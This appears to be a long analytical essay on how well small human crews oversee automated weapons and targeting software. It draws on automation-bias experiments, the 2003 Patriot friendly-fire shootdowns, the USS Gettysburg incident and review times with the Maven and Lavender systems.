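People may also loaf when their partner is a machine. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to search pictures of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, and others received boards that a robot had apparently inspected and marked. The robot marked every defect in the first three rounds and missed five in the last. People working after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, while people working alone found 4.2. Yet those working after the robot uncovered almost all of each board and did not rush.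 A record of which screens an operator opened, and for how long, would not have revealed the problem.

The same effect can occur when one person checks another's work after it is finished. Cymek and colleagues cite an experiment in which two people inspected chemical products one after the other. When the second inspector saw that the first made almost no errors, the second checked less often over time and missed more defects. A senior officer who approves targets after a reliable junior has reviewed them is in a similar position.

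### What the second person is worth

Suppose each of two people misses 40% of a machine's errors, which is about the share of unannounced events that people with the aid missed in Skitka's first experiment. If they miss errors independently, both miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If their misses tend to coincide, the share is higher:

Share both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

Here m is each person's miss rate and r is the correlation between their misses. If each person misses 40% of errors and the correlation is 0.5, the pair misses 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24, or 28%. When one person misses an error, the other also misses it 70% of the time. With full correlation, they miss the same errors, so the pair misses 40%, as one person would alone.

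Loafing also raises each person's miss rate. If each partner finds 25% fewer errors than they would alone, as in the 2018 experiments, someone who would have found 60% of the errors finds 45% and misses 55%.

| Correlation between misses | Pair misses, if both keep up their effort | Pair misses, if each finds 25% fewer errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 43% |
| 1 | 40% | 55% |

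A pair that loafs and has correlated misses can therefore do worse than one person who knows that nobody else is checking. With this much loafing, the pair is no better than one person once the correlation reaches about 0.4. The table combines numbers from different tasks, so it illustrates the problem but does not predict how a real crew would perform. By these figures, removing the second person might raise the share of errors missed from 16% to 40%, or might not raise it at all.

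Giving the two people separate information should make their errors less correlated. One might listen to radio replies from aircraft while the other watches the main display. Withholding the software's recommendation from one person could have a similar effect. In Skitka's study, people without the aid missed only 3% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 41% for people who had it. If one member of a pair judged the evidence before seeing the recommendation, the pair might miss very few errors. This would take longer, so a busy crew would have to reserve it for decisions with serious consequences.

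Separate duties help people keep up their effort, because nobody else is doing the same job. Rules that two people must verify a decision are likely to work better if they state what each person must check and require a record of who checked it.

Real crews also have some advantages over the pairs in these experiments. Skitka's co-pilots were students with arithmetic to do, and Cymek, Jahn and Manzey's partners could not talk to each other. In the A350 trial, one pilot apparently found his own mistake while explaining his decision to the captain. The laboratory results probably understate the value of a colleague who is trained to ask questions. They apply better to two people who silently watch the same screen, and an organisation could probably remove one of those people without missing many more errors.

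### Experience with AI and military training

Choosing and training people well might matter more than adding a second checker. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries to see how experience with AI affects reliance on it. Participants identified aircraft, received advice from either software or a human analyst, and could then change their answers.

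People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most experienced. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident about it. The researchers did not assign people different amounts of experience, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the pattern. If experience is the cause, a short introductory course could make operators worse at checking the AI's advice. Two operators who took the same course might then make the same mistakes.

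For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the international survey. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, and their trust in the software better matched its reliability. The opposite result was plausible, since officers who expect to make fast decisions might rely on software more.

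This is some of the best recent evidence that a small, well-trained military crew might resist bad advice. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's teaching about AI and warfare contributed, but say they cannot prove it. Another possible explanation is that the cadets had about two more years than the public, whose survey was complete by mid-2023, to become familiar with AI tools and their mistakes. The cadets were also volunteers, fewer than half of those invited. They typically spent 12 minutes on the survey, which did not test how they would perform in the fifth hour of a watch or with a queue of recommendations waiting.

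### When checking makes a reliable system worse

People who check a machine can also reject correct recommendations. Researchers call this algorithm aversion when someone prefers their own judgement despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin argue that algorithm aversion can do as much harm as automation bias. They cite the Vincennes, whose crew acted against correct data from the ship's Aegis system.

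In Skitka's first experiment, human checking added little accuracy. The aid alone was right on 88 of the 100 events, and people using it got 88.67 right. They caught about 5.6 of its 12 errors but went wrong on about five of the 88 events it had handled correctly. If the software were right 97% of the time, like the best planning tool in the US Air Force's 2025 trial, people who caught and introduced errors at the same rates would correct about 1.4 of every 100 recommendations and go wrong on about 5.5 that were correct, lowering accuracy to 93%. However, some of the errors people introduced were probably slips, such as pressing a button too late, and a person who only has to veto bad recommendations would have fewer chances to make them.

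A second person who can veto recommendations will stop more bad ones but also more good ones. For example, if software makes 1,000 recommendations and is right 97% of the time, 30 are wrong. Assume each person rejects 60% of the wrong recommendations and 2% of the right ones, and the correlation between the two people's decisions is 0.5 for both wrong and right recommendations.

| Who can reject a recommendation | Wrong ones rejected, out of 30 | Right ones rejected, out of 970 |
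|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 18 | 19 |
| Either of two people | 22 | 29 |
| Two people, only if both agree | 14 | 10 |

If every mistake mattered equally, having one person check the recommendations would be slightly worse than having no check, and letting either of two people reject a recommendation would be worse still. Requiring both people to agree before rejecting one is the only arrangement here that improves accuracy, but it also lets through more wrong recommendations than the other two kinds of check, 16 out of 30.

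However, some mistakes are much worse than others. Letting either of two people reject a recommendation stops about four more wrong recommendations than relying on one person, and about ten more right ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong recommendation could destroy an airliner and a needless rejection only delays a strike. But a ship under missile attack may not survive a needless rejection, so the second person's veto could do more harm than good there.

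## Vetoing an engagement in seconds: the Patriot air defence system

The US Army's Patriot system shoots down missiles and aircraft, so its crews can cause deaths by holding fire as well as by firing. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, they engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Patriot crews also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. In both cases the system reported an enemy missile that did not exist, and nobody stopped the engagement in time.

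### Who can stop a launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station on the back of a truck. U.S. Air Forces Central describes a crew of three in the station: a tactical control officer, a tactical control assistant and a communications specialist. When the officer authorises fire, an enlisted soldier launches the missile, according to the U.S. Army's *MOS 14E* (2019). Patriot needs fewer people and less equipment than other air defence systems of similar range, and its one radar does the work of nine in other systems.

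The crew's display shows a symbol for each object the radar tracks, along with the software's classification. Patriot can also query an aircraft through identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The crew depends on its battalion headquarters for a wider view, and a tactical director there coordinates several batteries. An Air Force authority above the battalion grants permission to engage.

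John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he explains that Patriot's semi-automatic setting is its approval mode and its automatic setting is its override mode. An operator can abort a missile in flight in either mode. Hawley's main complaint about automatic mode is that it gives operators few points at which they can influence an engagement without taking over completely.

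Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a US system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of error because they were planning for nuclear war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly among enemy aircraft and missiles. Early studies by Hawley and others suggested that Patriot's rules would handle ambiguous tracks badly, and when the Army introduced the system in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews began using the mode in combat in the 1991 Gulf War, against Iraqi Scud missiles. Those engagements were too fast and complex for a person to control each step.

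### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the shooting down of a Tornado on the night of 22 March 2003. The aircraft was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. An IFF query got no reply. The crew fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command concluded that the Patriot crew had acted in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules.

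The anti-radiation missile label on the screen was weak evidence. The classification criteria covered such missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. One criterion was the lack of an IFF reply, so the missing reply could not also serve as independent confirmation of the label. The inquiry thought that the Tornado's IFF equipment had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning, and that the crew therefore did not know it was not replying.

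The Patriot crew also had little independent information. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry believed that a better view of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. The crew lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. A power failure might have stopped the Tornado from responding in that mode too, but the inquiry considered the missing codes a contributing factor.

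The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so they could have vetoed the engagement by delaying, without proof that the aircraft was friendly. But if the target had been a missile, the delay might have killed them. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

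Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives a much shorter time for the same decision, less than ten seconds. The two times may be measured from different points, such as when the track appeared and when the crew had to commit. The British figure allows more time for a human veto, but even a minute is short.

### How a crew could use the minute

The British inquiry does not divide the minute into steps. The times in this table are assumptions, chosen to add up to 60 seconds.

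| Step | Assumed time | What the Tornado crew had |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the track and its label | 5 seconds | A clear symbol on the display |
| Recover the wider picture | 20 seconds | No direct link to headquarters |
| Question the classification | 15 seconds | Broad criteria and no IFF reply |
| Consult higher command | 15 seconds | A radio relay through another battery |
| Hold fire or stop the launch | 5 seconds | Their own decision to make |

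One person doing every step in turn would finish just in time. If a crew instead had 15 seconds to veto an automatic launch, noticing the track and stopping the launch would take ten, leaving five seconds for the three steps in between, which need 50. If the crew had less than ten seconds, as Hawley reports, they could only accept or reject the label on sight.

A second qualified person would shorten the middle steps by calling headquarters while the first worked out what was flying nearby and questioned the label. The whole process would then take 45 seconds. A single operator who already knew what was flying nearby would need only 40. On these figures, keeping up with the situation beforehand saves slightly more time than adding a second person, and it is the only thing that helps when just ten seconds are available.

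Long, quiet watches make it hard for crews to keep up with the situation. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In 2004, he asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could be vigilant at the right moment.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Units left Patriot in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready. In effect, they added an approval step to a system designed to fire unless an operator stopped it.

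On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying over central Iraq on their way back to their aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's findings. One Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to the command centre, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the fighting, also reported a missile and decided that it was a target. The matching reports made people at all three sites "increasingly confident" that the threat was real.

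According to Hawley, the tactical director then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the batteries to prepare to fire, but they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either did not know which mode they were in or forgot under pressure. The missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of one F/A-18.

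The Washington Post describes the command centre's order as an order to launch. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes Central Command's summary, which is closer to Hawley's account. According to the summary, the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", and soldiers broke the procedures for obtaining that status. The difference matters because an order to launch would mean that the second look took place and produced the wrong answer, whereas in Hawley's version it never finished.

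The accounts also differ on what the radars detected. Central Command said operators mistook the jet for a missile, but its summary did not explain how. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference. In his account, the system showed a missile where there was nothing, and the interceptor, which has its own seeker, found the F/A-18 while searching for that missile. If he is right, the second battery was a poor cross-check on the first, because both used the same kind of radar and software and interference could have misled both.

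The engagement could still have been stopped after launch. An Army board concluded that the evidence available by then justified aborting the missiles, and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley thought this was hindsight. White had radioed that he could see the launch, and his father said the missiles reached his son in less than ten seconds. In that time, the director would have had to realise that his order had started an unintended engagement, and then recognise that the target was false. Central Command eventually decided against disciplinary action.

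The standby arrangement failed because the effect of one person's order depended on a setting at another site. The same order would have been harmless if the batteries had been in semi-automatic mode. Commanders had created extra time for a veto but had not made clear to everyone which action would end that time.

### Experience and training

Hawley puts much more blame on the crews' inexperience and limited training than on their size. In his view, the Army left the 1991 war overconfident about Patriot. It then assigned less experienced people to the crews and gave them less training, while relying more on automatic mode. He warned of the dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper. After 2003, a senior member of the Army's investigating team told him that he had predicted everything that happened.

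Other Army findings support him. A briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said tactical control officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had atrophied. The Army's board of inquiry criticised training that consisted of "rote drills". Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, explain that crews were learning air battles in much the same way as equipment set-up, so a crew could complete every step of a drill correctly without understanding the battle.

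Hawley and colleagues also compared how long people train before taking responsibility for a console. The US figures are estimates from experts on Patriot.

| Position | Minimum time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot tactical control officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot tactical control assistant | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot tactical control officer | 31 months |
| US air traffic controller for en route flights | 28 months |

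More than half of the US assistants' formal course was about maintenance, so the difference in preparation for air battles was larger than the table suggests. Israel also selected its officers from the best sergeants and automatically took anyone who failed a periodic test off alert duty. An Israeli control station on alert had three officers, all lieutenants or captains. A US station also had three people, but only one was the officer who made the decision. Two crews of the same size can therefore differ greatly in how many members are qualified to object. The comparison does not show that the Israeli crews made fewer mistakes, and Hawley and colleagues do not claim to know the right length of training.

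Hawley concluded that Patriot in the hands of a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Such a crew still has a veto but lacks the knowledge to use it. He added that officials often treated the requirement for "positive human control" as met if someone was sitting at the console.

His argument is persuasive, especially as he had set out much of it 11 years before the shootdowns. But training may not have been enough to save the Tornado. A more experienced crew would have seen the same symbol, had the same poor radio link and received no reply from the aircraft. The Defense Science Board put more weight on those technical failures. It found that IFF performed very poorly throughout the war, as it had in many exercises, and that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield.

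Experience might have helped most by making crews suspicious of the software's label. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during 30 days in which Patriot engaged nine missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. Even if the software mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and almost a third of its missile reports would be wrong. Two of the 11 actual US Patriot engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. Crews whose training had emphasised threats and not false alarms had little reason to expect such a high share.

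### What the Army changed

The quickest reform came after the second shootdown, when the Air Force barred Patriot crews from engaging anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This should reduce mistakes like the one over Kuwait, because someone with a wider view has to agree. But ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask. Hawley thought the rule had effectively taken Patriot out of the fight. The rule was not tested in that war, because there were no more missiles for Patriot to stop and it did not fire again. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

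The Army also added satellite radio links at battalion headquarters and improved the software for identifying tracks. Training began to include situations like those of 2003, and instructors taught crews how to query the system's classifications. Hawley thought the most important change was the Army's acceptance that the system could be wrong. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes a later desktop course that introduced less experienced crews to the kind of reasoning experts use.

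One reform the Army tested did concern the number of people. This was a battalion-level Fire Coordination Center, modelled on the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser, which might take over the decision to fire. Hawley wrote that the Army was implicitly recognising that "two people inside a van" (presumably the control officer and assistant, without the communications specialist) could no longer conduct engagements. The new centre would bring more people and information to each decision, but its staff also had to show that they could decide quickly enough.

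The unit trained until the summer of 2006, but in the test it made mistakes much like those of 2003, including simulated friendly-fire shootdowns. Tracks still disappeared or merged wrongly, and network connections failed. This does not prove that the larger team was a bad idea, because the unit had not met its training goals before the test began. Army evaluators concluded that the existing training standard did not prepare operators well enough for the new software. An organisation that adds people and software without updating its training may get little benefit from either.

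Hawley found that by 2017 courses were still not substantially longer, and most of the changes were additions to old lessons. He also found that routine personnel moves took soldiers out of the control station before they became fully proficient. Crews in software tests still made errors like those of 2003, particularly when events departed from the script. These are one expert's observations, and he had been recommending longer training for years, but they match what he and others recorded in the 2006 test.

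### The case for automatic mode

Closer human control can make the defence dangerously slow if many missiles arrive together. A crew that took even ten seconds to approve each of 12 engagements would need two minutes, by which time some missiles might already have landed. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) argues that there is no realistic alternative to automation because threats now approach so fast and air defence is so complex. Hawley also accepts that automatic mode is clearly necessary against a mass ballistic missile attack, which could overwhelm people who insist on controlling each engagement. He regards both too little and too much trust in the system as errors.

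The results of 2003 support this argument. None of the nine missiles that crews engaged caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. A slower procedure might have saved three airmen but let a missile through, killing many more people. The Defense Science Board agreed that heavy missile attacks require a largely automatic system. But it objected that the war in Iraq involved only a few missiles among thousands of friendly flights, and it recommended giving operators more control.

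A small crew of air defenders stayed behind to protect Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar when Iran attacked it in June 2025. They fired the largest salvo of Patriot missiles in US military history, according to The War Zone's *Largest Patriot Missile Salvo In U.S. Military History* (2025). This is evidence that a few people can defend a base against a heavy attack, but weaker evidence that they can also protect friendly aircraft, since the base was nearly empty.

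Using automatic mode for missiles and semi-automatic mode for aircraft would give people more time where mistakes are most likely and leave the fastest threats to the machine, but it protects aircraft only if the system classifies them correctly. It would not have prevented the loss of the F/A-18, because the batteries were in automatic mode only for ballistic missiles and the system reported a ballistic missile. Commanders could instead choose the mode by what else is in the air, using automatic mode during a mass attack or after friendly aircraft have left the area.

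### A larger team on USS Gettysburg

Kahn and colleagues regard the Army's Patriot policies as biased towards the system and the Navy's Aegis policies as biased towards the human. They caution that people under stress can make fatal mistakes in either arrangement. A month after they published this comparison, an Aegis cruiser shot down a friendly aircraft.

On the night of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was in the Red Sea with the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. Within about a minute, the cruiser fired two missiles at two Super Hornets returning to the carrier. The first missile hit its target, forcing the crew to eject, and the second missed. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

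The investigation found that the captain had poor situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. This was partly because the watch in the combat information centre changed while the aircraft were returning. According to The Washington Times (2025), the incoming operators did not know that the ship's IFF system had malfunctioned. The Super Hornets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts, although several other sources of information should have identified them as friendly.

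Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. Task & Purpose reports that physical and psychological factors may have reduced the watch team's ability to understand what was happening, and that fatigue was common across the carrier strike group.

The Navy published the investigation in December 2025, in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations*. In its statement, which Janes quotes, the Navy named three causes: too little training with the rest of the group, a lack of cohesion within it, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague, including a superior, is making a mistake.

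None of those causes is a shortage of people. The Aegis air defence teams in the Navy's earlier experiments had about eight members, compared with three in a Patriot control station. A larger team gives the captain more colleagues who might object, but the incoming watch on the Gettysburg did not know that the IFF system was faulty. Knowing this would have helped them object, so telling them at the handover might have done more good than adding another operator.

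## Reviewing targets at high volume: small targeting cells and the Maven system

A Patriot crew has seconds to decide because a missile may be about to hit it. People who choose targets for an air campaign often have no such deadline, since a building will still be there the next day and a strike does not go ahead until someone approves it. Their time pressure comes from the number of targets. An officer who must review 80 targets an hour has 45 seconds for each, and spending ten minutes on one doubtful target leaves 38 seconds for each of the others.

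The US military's main software for this work is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Maven makes it possible for fewer people to review each recommendation, but given this growth, it has not reduced the number of people involved in the work overall.

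### From detection to strike

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) lists the steps that soldiers practised: finding possible targets, identifying and locating them, filtering them to the lawful and valid ones, ranking them, assigning them to units and firing. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the software's role in more detail.

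| Step | What Maven does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Find and identify | Marks possible targets in satellite images and drone video | Confirm or correct the label |
| Locate | Combines data from many sensors on one map | Interpret the combined picture |
| Filter | Shows where friendly forces and civilians are | Judge whether the target is lawful and valid |
| Assign | Ranks the available aircraft and weapons by time, distance and fuel | Choose one |
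| Approve | Sends the request up the chain of command | Approve or reject it |
| Assess | Stores reports of the damage | Judge the result |

Maven works in approval mode. It does the most at the start and end of the targeting process, where it finds objects and matches them to weapons. Neither Probasco nor CSIS describes software that decides whether a target is lawful.

The person who approves a strike sees the work of all the earlier steps on one screen. This is convenient, but it can make a weak case look stronger. If a database wrongly lists a building as a barracks, the map, the weapon ranking and the strike request may all repeat the mistake, and the approver has nothing independent to check them against.

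Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have since extended what Maven does. According to CSIS, analysts can question them in plain language, and the models can look for patterns across thousands of detections and help develop courses of action. An anonymous official at the US agency that produces Maven's image-recognition models estimated that the language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Their output is also harder to check than an image label, because a reviewer can see whether a picture shows a truck but would need more than a minute to confirm a pattern drawn from thousands of detections.

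### Twenty people and two thousand

Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the US targeting cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many people regard that cell as the most efficient in US military history. The corps's cell had about 20 people, while the 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". CSIS dates the comparison to the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024.

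Probasco does not define "performance". General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project, judged its progress by "the efficiency of targeting", which suggests the term means speed or output per person. Probasco gives no error rate for either cell and no measure of civilian harm. The exercises included legal review, in which soldiers had to filter out unlawful targets, but Probasco does not report how many they faced or how many they caught. The exercises ranged from simulations to live fire at practice targets, so a mistake would not have killed any civilians.

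The headcounts may not be comparable either. The figure of 20 covers only the cell, while the 2,000 seem to include people who supported the cell in 2003. The 20 also exclude engineers from the 21 or more companies that worked on Maven, who improved the software between exercises. These differences probably exaggerate the saving, but it would still be large if the true ratio were ten to one. Probasco's team observed one exercise and interviewed many of the people involved. The claim is decent evidence that 20 people can process targets as fast as a much larger staff once did, but it is almost no evidence of how many bad targets they would reject.

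Maven's labels were often wrong at the time. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, which Bloomberg published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

Suppose Maven labels 1,000 objects and 600 of the labels are right. If analysts judge each label correctly 84% of the time, they accept 504 of the right ones and 64 of the 400 wrong ones, so 11% of the labels they accept are wrong. This assumes that analysts have their usual time to look and are not misled by the same things as the software. CSIS says the software has improved a lot since 2024, so today's figures may be much better. A correct label only identifies an object, and someone still has to decide whether it is a lawful target.

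There is also some evidence that soldiers in a small cell can notice the software's weaknesses. During Maven's development, they saw that changing weather was making an algorithm less accurate, and they worked with its developers to improve it. But this was a general decline over many images, which is easier to notice than one wrong target in a queue.

### How many seconds each target gets

One targeting officer estimated that he could sign off on 30 targets an hour without Maven and 80 with it, Bloomberg reported in 2024. That gives him 120 seconds per target without the software and 45 with it.

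Army leaders hope to go much further and make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour. If a cell of 20 made all of them and did nothing else, it would have 20 × 3,600 / 1,000 = 72 person-seconds for each. If its members spent only 70% of their time on decisions, the level above which operators in other studies began to perform worse, each decision would get about 50 person-seconds. With the same 70% limit, but with the 20 split across three shifts and seven on duty at once, each would get about 18. But the Army's goal is for firing units in general, and several cells could share the work. The total also includes decisions to dismiss a target, so rejecting a bad recommendation adds as much to it as approving a good one.

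An officer might look briefly at every target and spend the rest of the hour on the doubtful ones. The next table is based on assumed times of 20 seconds for a first look at each target and ten minutes more for a full check. A full check might mean finding out how old the images are, comparing the site with public maps and calling an analyst.

| Reviewers and rate | Person-seconds per target | Full checks possible each hour | Share of targets fully checked |
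|---|---|---|---|
| One officer, 30 an hour | 120 | 5 | 17% |
| One officer, 80 an hour | 45 | 3 | 4% |
| Twenty people, 1,000 an hour | 72 | 87 | 9% |

If 1% of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the cell of 20 receives ten bad ones an hour. If it chose which recommendations to check fully at random, it would fully check about one of the ten. It could catch most of them if a 20-second first look reliably showed which targets needed more attention. That first look therefore has to show reasons for doubt, such as an old photograph or a school nearby, as well as the software's evidence for the strike.

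Averages can make review look more rushed than it is. One decision may cover 30 buildings on the same air base. A military may also have studied a fixed site for years before a war, so the final approval only confirms earlier work. Lawyers, intelligence analysts and others may have examined the target before the officer sees it. But someone who approves a whole base may approve a building that no longer belongs to it, and a careful check from ten years ago may be wrong today.

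Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, gave a much lower figure in October 2026. Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, reports his claim that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, while one person with AI can now do it in four hours. Assuming a 40-hour week, that cuts the time per strike from four person-hours to 14.4 seconds. Sankar's company sells the software, and he was talking about planning, much of which is matching targets with weapons and routes. People may review the plan separately. But if those four person-hours used to include checking the target for problems, that check now needs to be a separate step.

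### What happens to the time saved

The best argument for Maven is that analysts had very little time to think before it. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, told an interviewer in March 2026 that analysts had spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. CSIS describes staff consulting several unconnected systems, including printouts from terminals in different places. This work was slow, and Probasco adds that doing it by hand created many opportunities for error.

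Suppose an analyst spends an hour on each target, with 58 minutes for gathering data and two for analysis. If software halves the gathering time and the analyst still has an hour, the analyst has 31 minutes for analysis. A small cell could then make far better decisions than a large one did before. But if commanders use the saved time to process more targets, the analyst handles nearly twice as many and still spends only two minutes analyzing each.

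This makes the officer's estimate in Bloomberg hard to interpret. His time per target fell from 120 seconds to 45, so most of the time saved went to reviewing more targets. But if gathering data had taken 97% of the original 120 seconds, he was spending less than four seconds on judgement, and 45 seconds with all the data on the screen would be a big improvement. Cukor's percentages are a rough recollection by someone with a stake in the project, and they may not apply to an officer who only signs off on targets. To find out whether Maven helps its reviewers, a military would need to measure how long they spend examining the evidence before and after its introduction.

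Software can also review material that people would never reach. In 2022, the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Even a staff of 2,000 could not keep up. If software compared new images with old ones, it could flag a new playground or a new wall as easily as a missile launcher. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent such harm, and so do not get them.

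### Reported review times in Gaza

The best-known report of very short target reviews is Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the Gaza war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day. The check was mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although the officers knew that the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases.

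The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The two accounts are partly compatible, because busy staff could spend only 20 seconds on an examination the rules require. The officers were anonymous and outsiders cannot inspect the records, so the review times they reported remain allegations.

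At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If 10% were wrong, the list contained about 3,700 errors. Checking that each target was a man would catch some of these errors, but would miss a man who shared a militant's name. More time would not have helped much if reviewers had spent it on the same check. The American officer's 45 seconds is about twice as long, but the jobs differ because Maven's image recognition mostly labels objects, while Lavender reportedly rated people.

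### The war on Iran and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. CSIS writes that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before Maven. The Intercept (2026) gives about the same daily number for both countries combined, so the American share is uncertain. Harper reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, later said US forces had struck 13,000 targets in 38 days.

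A thousand strikes in a day is about 42 an hour, roughly half the rate at which one officer said he could approve targets with Maven, so the number does not show that people rushed their reviews on the first day. Whether they did depends on how many reviewers there were and how much they had checked before the war. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time people have to review each target is "exceedingly small", but he did not give a figure.

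On that first day, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in the southern city of Minab, a few yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians died, including 120 children, while KEYT reports that Iranian state media put the toll at 182. The research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, and ProPublica notes that the United States was the only country in the conflict known to have Tomahawks. President Trump initially blamed Iran without giving evidence.

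The building had once been part of the base. ProPublica reports that maps had marked it as a school since at least 2013. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that satellite images show it had separate entrances by early 2016, and that an outdoor play area appears on Google Earth from 2017. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites the New York Times' report that US investigators had preliminarily found the United States responsible, and says that the strike relied on outdated targeting data.

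The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared. Michigan Public (2026) reported the start of a formal investigation in March. An official said in KEYT's account that investigators sent their findings to US Central Command in April, but that the command wanted to look further into what had happened. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported pressure from Congress in July.

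Officials have instead given their explanations to journalists, usually anonymously. O'Connor summarises these reports as blaming old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Decoder writes that the military missed a note that the target was a school. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* relies on sources who blamed people, and describes early speculation about AI as wrong. The official in KEYT's report said the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

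These accounts are compatible. A person may have entered or kept the wrong description years ago, and others may later have trusted software that displayed it. In that case AI did not choose the school, but staff might still have relied on it too much by assuming someone had checked what it showed. Until the Pentagon publishes its evidence, nobody outside the department can say how much each failure contributed.

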